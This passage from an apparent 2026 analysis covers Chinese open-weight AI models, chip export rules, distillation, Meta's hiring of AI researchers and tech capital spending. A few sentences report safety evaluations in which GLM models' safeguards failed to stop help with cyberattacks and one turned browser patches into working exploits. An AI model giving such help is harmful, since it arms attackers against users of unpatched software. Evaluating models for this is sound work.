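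Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A hospital or a bank could run the model on its own servers and keep its data private, while a household would have to trust whoever hosts it.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. In December 2025 it released AutoGLM, an open-source personal agent that operates a phone by looking at its screen. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work.

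The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese models, which matters for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The project would be an important test of whether a leading laboratory can do without Nvidia.

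Giving away weights brings these firms foreign users who would hesitate to send their data to China. It also suits companies that are short of chips, since people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. They give a good idea of China's position only because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they can miss a strong closed model from ByteDance or Alibaba.

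*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, so the lag on December 3 was 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

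The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, or 52 days if measured on October 23, when people could first use the model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95, so Moonshot has recently been catching up faster.

Other tests show larger gaps. In October, Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

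| Who measured it | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The difference comes partly from timing and partly from the ability tested. Barry published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so his figure describes an older set of models. It isn't clear, though, that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but level on cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By that test, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier on hacking than it was overall.

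The gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which are harder to train for. Kimi K3.1 Pro may show the same effect. In October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In between, Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to private tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

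All of these figures understate the distance between laboratories, because they count from the date an American firm releases a model. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind Anthropic, not three. OpenAI has published mathematical results from a model it has not released. Chinese firms have unreleased models too, but Moonshot needs customers and prestige, and it released its model's weights within two weeks of launch. American firms have more reasons to hold models back, including safety testing and the advantage of using them for their own research.

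The one-month delay that worries Zuckerberg would use up about a third of America's lead by Raschka's measure, or a smaller share if the hidden lead is larger. But a lead of a few months matters little for some dangers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes tests in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six versions.

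### Chips, and the rules on renting them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has revised the rules many times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes such exports, estimated that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. So far, demand has been weaker than that estimate assumes. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and Beijing has pressed them to buy domestic ones.

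Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Developers can send training data to a data centre in another country and download the finished model. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of selling this kind of access, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

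An interim final rule from the US Commerce Department took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies while the department collects comments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Enforcing it will be difficult because officials must find out who is using a chip as well as where it is. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking for records on whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation.

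China's chips cannot yet fill the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the performance of each chip by the number produced and finds that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Alibaba introduced its own chip in September, but it faces some of the same manufacturing limits.

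The tightest limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia an advantage of about 100-fold, so Huawei's output of computing power would be around 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only 11% even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory.

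Electricity and buildings are a much smaller problem. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. But *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

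Chinese models are only months behind despite having so little hardware. Efficient engineering explains part of this, as do rented and smuggled chips. The shortage may also affect deployment and research before it affects the quality of the best models. A laboratory can concentrate its chips on training one excellent model, but serving hundreds of millions of agents takes chips every day, and so do the many small experiments that automated research would require.

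### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a third way to make up for scarce chips. It takes far less computing than developing the same skills from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models with this method.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those conversations to DeepSeek. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) wrote that in November the US government and American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. To illustrate the possible effect, he describes the American lead growing from 3–6 months to 9.

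That is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet. Distillation works best for catching up, since the stronger model has to exist before anyone can copy it. A firm that relied on it entirely would always be a few months behind. But in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, so Moonshot must be doing a good deal of its own research. Blocking distillation completely would be hard, because American models' answers are widely available online and a developer can buy access through a company in another country.

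### What the government wants

China's main policy on AI is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, published in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan sets no date for AGI or superintelligence.

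The government is more worried about AI companions. In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and engages people emotionally. The draft required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a person take over when someone talks about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It also barred companies from designing AI to replace human relationships. Many people outside China would like similar rules, although companies would have to monitor intimate conversations closely to judge users' emotional states.

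Several older laws apply to agents. China's privacy law requires companies to get separate consent before handling sensitive information such as financial accounts. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from bypassing technical barriers to take a rival's data. That law could hurt an assistant like Doubao's, which worked in apps whose makers had not agreed to it. The government wants agents nearly everywhere by 2030, but it also has laws that help the largest apps keep them out.

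### Manus and Meta

Beijing's strongest intervention concerned Butterfly Effect, a startup that had already left China. In March 2025, when it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, the company launched Manus, an agent that could browse the web, write reports and analyse data without supervision. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) recounts that the company became a Singapore business in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion.

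Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation into Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus. Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

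Separating the companies also caused problems for customers. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, and gave them until August 23 to save it. It resumed independent operations under its founders at the start of September. Its ownership remained unsettled, with talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

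Meta still entered the market for personal agents, launching Muse a week after the order. The order probably affects Chinese founders more, because they now know that moving to Singapore does not put their company beyond Beijing's reach. This will keep some technology in China, but it may also persuade founders to leave earlier, before they have built anything the government would want to keep.

Manus had no frontier model of its own and built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Beijing was therefore protecting the skill of turning models into useful products, which it evidently considers a matter of national security.

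### Racing, or spreading AI widely

American politicians and executives often describe a race with China to superintelligence. Wu's roadmap and Alibaba's experiments in self-improvement are the best public evidence for that view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company's goal is AGI. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses.

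The evidence on the other side is mostly about what the government and the firms do. The government's AI Plus plan measures adoption, and the most visible use of Alibaba's Qwen so far has been to sell tea. On the day Alibaba announced its self-improvement results, its chairman, Joe Tsai, said at the 2026 conference that the aim was to guide AI "from technological breakthroughs toward value creation". Forrester, a research firm, thought superintelligence might be a distant goal for Alibaba and described the company's approach as practical, focused on infrastructure, platforms and expansion abroad.

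The chip shortage makes these accounts hard to tell apart. A firm that badly wanted superintelligence but had few chips would also release open models, look for efficient methods and earn money from everyday products in the meantime. So China's emphasis on practical uses could reflect a choice or a lack of alternatives. If Alibaba and DeepSeek suddenly got a supply of good chips, the racing account would look much stronger if they put most of them into larger training runs and automated research, and weaker if they used them to serve more customers.

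For now, the government's policy fits a goal of wide AI use better than a race to superintelligence, though at least Alibaba and DeepSeek also want to reach the frontier. These aims conflict less than the debate implies, because Beijing can benefit from ambitious laboratories without directing them towards superintelligence. It could also change its policy quickly. Since it can undo a $2 billion purchase in another country, it could probably make its largest firms pool their chips for one model without first announcing a race.

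## The contest for AI researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model, and the companies in this race keep hiring them from one another. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta tried to rebuild its entire AI effort by hiring from its rivals. It spent so much, so quickly, that its results are a good test of whether a latecomer can catch up by spending heavily on researchers.

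### The Scale AI deal

Scale AI labels the data that developers use to train models, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, whose 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI work. Fortune (2025) called the deal the "world's most expensive acqui-hire", a term for a deal made mainly to recruit a company's staff.

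The $14.3 billion figure comes from Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the price at around $15 billion in cash, and Meta (2025) told investors that it had invested $15.1 billion in private companies that quarter, including Scale. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to move with Wang.

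For that sum, Meta got almost half of a company as well as Wang and his colleagues. If the stake kept its value, hiring them cost Meta very little. But the deal itself put that value at risk, because Google and OpenAI now had to consider whether to send training data to a firm partly owned by a competitor.

Meta had already tried to buy whole companies, including Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

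### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg founded Meta Superintelligence Labs on June 30, a month before his public letter. In a memo that Fortune printed in full, he moved the Llama teams, the product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, into one division under Wang. He also announced a smaller lab within the division, later known as TBD Lab, to build the next generation of models and reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

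The memo named eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The eleventh, Johan Schalkwyk, had left a senior engineering post at Google for a voice-AI start-up. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and two of the recruits, Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren, had helped create OpenAI's. Another, Jack Rae, had led pre-training, the first stage of training, for Gemini.

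The memo left out the three researchers who had launched OpenAI's Zurich office, whose move to Meta had been reported days earlier. Over the next few weeks Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who ran the team building Apple's AI models, and at least three of Pang's Apple colleagues. In July Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, the new lab's chief scientist.

In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025), Goldman pointed out the risk that Meta's many AI scientists might not welcome Wang, who was not a computer scientist, as their head.

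### What Meta paid

The most famous figure comes from Altman, a competitor, who said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff "$100 million signing bonuses", and even more than that in pay. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest". Lucas Beyer, one of the three from Zurich, said they had received no such bonus.

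Bosworth denied that Meta made such offers to everyone, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he also said a few leadership roles did "command a premium". Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. A huge figure made the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal, while Meta did not want every engineer it interviewed to expect $100 million.

Journalists' figures for individual pay packages are more useful, though they come mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collects several. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, would get $250 million over four years, perhaps $100 million in the first. Bloomberg put Pang's package at more than $200 million over several years.

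The largest offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he received top bonuses and Meta's shares performed extremely well. Meta called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

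Meta does not publish what individual researchers earn. It has said that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

Meta's capital spending helps explain the size of its offers. The company planned to spend at least $64 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, while Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year. A researcher on that package who made the spending 0.1% more productive would roughly cover their own pay. That is plausible for someone who decides which large training runs to attempt, but much less plausible for the fiftieth person hired.

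### Counter-offers and early exits

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". According to The Decoder, he promised to adjust pay and to fight for everyone who had an offer, but said he would not be unfair to their colleagues to keep them. In August 2025 OpenAI announced special awards for about a third of its workforce (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). Key researchers stood to receive millions of dollars over two years, so Meta's campaign cost OpenAI money even when they stayed.

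Meta's recruiting often failed. Chen said in December 2025 that Meta had pursued many people "quite unsuccessfully" and that half of his direct reports had turned it down (Fortune, 2025). He credited their belief in OpenAI's direction, though the special awards presumably also helped.

Some of Meta's hires left almost immediately. Ethan Knight spent less than a month in the new lab. Press reports said Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had left too, but Meta told The Verge, for *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, that neither had ever started there. The Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI, and had signed the paperwork, before Meta gave him the title of chief scientist. Meta responded, as The Decoder also reports, that he had held a leading role from the beginning, which is compatible with the Financial Times's account.

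Longer-serving employees left too. Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the division in its first two months, most of them veterans who had built core AI systems (TipRanks). That is a small number for a division of thousands, and Meta called it normal. Yann LeCun's departure was a more significant loss. He had founded FAIR in 2013 and shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, which put him at odds with a division whose main job was to build better ones. Late in 2025 he announced that he was leaving, and he started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026) includes his move in its census.

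In October 2025 Meta also cut about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs but spared the new lab. More layoffs followed in 2026. Longport, an investors' news service, reports that operating profit in the second quarter fell 8% from a year earlier and would have risen 9% without severance and legal costs. Even without severance, spending on pay grew, mainly because of technical hires. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the rebuilding was disorienting for the people who remained. In March Zuckerberg moved engineers into a unit where some found collecting data mind-numbing.

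Two of the most expensive recruits now work for competitors. Pang left for OpenAI early in 2026 after about seven months, as Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reports. His package depended on reaching milestones, so he probably collected only a fraction of it. If $200 million had been spread evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in seven months.

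Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 and stayed for eleven months. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse agent, and told colleagues the next day that he was going. He went to Anthropic, where he works on making models train and run more efficiently (InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic*, 2026). Wang still runs Meta's AI work.

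### Hiring the staff without buying the company

The Scale deal was a variation on an arrangement that technology companies began to use widely in 2024. A company hires a start-up's founders and some of its staff and pays to license its technology, but does not buy the start-up itself. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* lists three earlier examples: Microsoft and Inflection AI, Amazon and Adept AI, and Google and Character.AI.

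In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and the startup's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, returned to Google with part of their team. Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, had helped Google build an early chatbot in 2021. He had left in frustration when Google was slow to release it, and founded Character.AI with de Freitas. Google's payment let Character.AI's investors cash out much as they would have in a sale. The remaining employees kept the company and its chatbot, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini.

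This kind of deal is attractive partly because it can be faster. An American company that buys another for billions of dollars normally has to notify the antitrust authorities and wait for their review, but it may not have to if it only licenses the other company's technology and hires its staff. Regulators can still object. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared it. A 49% stake without votes, like Meta's in Scale, also doesn't give the buyer formal control.

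The buyer also avoids taking on products and employees it doesn't want, but this can be hard on the people left behind, who have to run a company without its founders.

In June 2026, however, Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI, less than two years after the deal. Google kept the licence and whatever he had contributed to Gemini. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced within days that he too was leaving, for Anthropic. California, where many of these researchers work, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

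### The moves of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab had the worst staff losses. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded it and raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. By April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), five of its founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July, saying that the role was damaging her health and that she wanted a narrower one. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

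AI researchers now move quickly between companies. Luke Metz, for example, left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Access to chips, as well as money, may help explain why a start-up worth $12 billion could not keep its founders. Kahn and Goldman (2026) note that new laboratories may struggle to get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers. A researcher whose idea takes 10,000 chips to test may prefer an employer that has them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports another motive: some researchers expect AI to take over more of their work and want to earn as much as they can before it does.

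Google lost more senior people in August, when Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with three other well-known researchers to found the start-up Discovery Loop. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, staff who spoke to Nolan (2026) blamed competitors' offers, low morale and a shift from open-ended science towards improving Gemini.

Anthropic gained the most. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper there. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) observed that Anthropic had quietly assembled the dream team for which Meta paid a fortune. Money also helped Anthropic recruit, because employees who receive shares before a company goes public can profit hugely when it does. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits come for the pay and not the mission. Anthropic also lost a researcher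 in September, who resigned out of fear that the company and its competitors were racing to build something nobody could control, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

### Who keeps their researchers

Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, which gives a broader picture than stories about famous people. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

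These ratios make fast-growing companies look better, since heavy hiring raises the ratio even if people leave at the usual rate. According to Zeki, Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. This rough correction shrinks Anthropic's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

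Meta's figure of 3 is poor for the company that made the most extravagant offers. But 21% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta, second only to the 25% who went to Anthropic. Meta seems to attract people more easily than it keeps them. Because the study counts every engineer equally, it cannot show whether a company is losing the few whose judgement matters most.

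### Between American and Chinese companies

Researchers also move between the United States and China. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead its research on AI models, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Zeki found that ByteDance was taking a growing share of technical hires in Asia, where American laboratories have invested less.

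The longer-standing flow of researchers is from China to America. Seven of the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo took their first degrees in China before working in America. If political tension led more such researchers to stay in or return to China, American laboratories could lose a good part of their supply. China has less need to recruit abroad than it once did, since DeepSeek built its reputation largely with researchers who trained in China.

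### Whether the money worked

The table sets Meta's hiring beside its results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Date | Researchers | Meta's new models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Before the hiring campaign | Llama 4: far behind the leaders |
| June–July 2025 | Wang, the eleven recruits and Pang join | None |
| October 2025 | Tulloch joins; Meta cuts 600 jobs | None |
| Early 2026 | Pang leaves | None |
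| April 2026 | | Muse Spark: fourth |
| July 2026 | | Muse Spark 1.1: 9 points behind the leader |
| September 2026 | Tulloch leaves | Muse Spark 1.3: 5 points behind |
| October 2026 | | Muse Wonder Full: 2 points behind |

Meta took about nine months to produce a competitive model and fifteen to come close to the best models, only a little longer than the "next year or so" in Zuckerberg's memo. The timing fits the view that the recruits were responsible for the improvement, but Meta also changed many other things in that period.

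Meta bought far more computing power. Its capital expenditure rose from $17.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $31.1 billion a year later. More chips help any team, but chips alone had not been enough for Llama 4, even though Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it made the model.

Meta could also copy methods that were no longer secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek published a detailed account of how to train one. Any competent team that added reasoning to Meta's models in 2025 would have improved them a great deal. But those methods were public for months before the hiring began, and the old organisation, which had the money and chips to use them, still had no reasoning model by June. The new people or the new management therefore probably sped up the recovery. The scores can't separate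 their effects, because Zuckerberg changed both at once.

It is less clear that Meta had to pay so much. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has far fewer chips than Meta and no reported pay packages on the same scale, yet its Kimi K3 was ahead of Meta's best model in August 2026. A company can evidently reach the frontier without offering anyone $250 million. But Meta may have had to pay more because it was in a hurry and was asking people to leave laboratories that were ahead of it.

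Google's experience suggests that losing star researchers does not immediately hurt a large laboratory. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index in late October, four months after Shazeer and Jumper left and two months after Dean did. The three may well have shaped the model before leaving, so any damage would show up only in later models.

Besides technical knowledge, star researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). This kind of knowledge becomes more valuable as laboratories publish less, because a competitor that can't read about a method has more reason to hire someone who has used it. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI.

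The same movement of researchers between companies makes a lead hard to protect. Since 2023 Tulloch has worked at OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta and Anthropic. He cannot lawfully take confidential documents with him, but he still remembers which experiments failed. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it extracted confidential information from prospective hires. Hiring is therefore a better way to catch up than to pull ahead, since a competitor can make the same people an offer the following year.

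## Spending on data centres and chips

The $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch would cover about four days of its spending on data centres and chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spend more than Meta. The four companies expect their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last for years, to total between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026.

### The four largest spenders

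Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' latest forecasts and their spending from July to September.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $78.7 billion | 118% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | 114% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | About $45 billion | About 30% |
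| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | 80% |
| All four | $720–740 billion | Over $210 billion | 84% |

Microsoft's quarterly figures are Fitzgerald's totals minus the other three companies' spending. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same forecasts for the year. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon also spends on warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter total.

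Spending is still accelerating. Google had spent $132 billion by the end of September and Meta $86 billion, so Google must spend $63 billion in the last quarter and Meta $49 billion to reach even the bottom of their ranges. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars. Melissa Otto of S&P Global forecasts that spending on technology infrastructure as a whole will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

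### Capex, leases and commitments

Companies also report what they have promised to spend later, and those sums are larger. Meta's came to about $825 billion in October, up from roughly $700 billion in July. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) divides the total into $355.7 billion of data centre and energy facility leases that have not yet begun, $454.5 billion of purchases that Meta cannot cancel, and up to $14.7 billion of further cloud computing.

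Adding Meta's capex for 2026 would bring the total close to a trillion dollars, but the sum would mean very little. Capex covers one year, while the leases start at various dates up to 2036. The categories also overlap, because a server that Meta has ordered is a purchase commitment now and becomes capex when Meta pays for it. Other commitments never become capex, because rented cloud computing and electricity are running costs. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, notes that most of the purchases are for AI infrastructure, but some are for making headsets and glasses.

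Leasing a data centre can keep its cost out of a company's capex for years. Meta owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald expects to cost a total of $41 billion. Meta's partners will provide about $33 billion of that, and Meta will pay rent from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. In its July results, Meta (2026) included in capex the principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. If these are finance leases, some of the partners' $33 billion will eventually appear in Meta's capex, but long after it was spent on construction.

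Adding up different companies' figures can also count the same chips twice. If Google buys a billion dollars' worth of chips and rents them to Meta, the purchase appears in Google's capex and the rent in Meta's commitments. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations.

The payments due soon are a better measure of the strain on Meta than the total. About $121 billion of its contracts fall due in 2027, up from $82 billion three months earlier. The actual amount may be higher because some contracts have variable prices and Meta discloses only the minimum it can determine, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026).

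### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their spending plans appear mainly as commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments in a securities filing on November 2, 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

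OpenAI's spending figures have changed more. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data centre programme with Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and planned to invest $500 billion over four years. By November, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. These totals cover different periods, and an executive's total is much easier to revise than a contract the company cannot cancel.

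The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025) reports that Sam Altman would eventually like OpenAI to add a gigawatt of compute every week, at a capital cost of more than $40 billion each. That would cost over $2 trillion a year, nearly three times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together will spend in 2026.

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that September that it would spend more. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, about $23 billion, which is slightly less than Google spent in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Tencent's capex fell by 24% in that quarter, to 13 billion yuan, and its managers said that the supply of AI chips had held back spending.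 Because American export controls limit that supply, Chinese capex is a poor guide to how much these companies would like to spend.

### From money to a model: Prometheus

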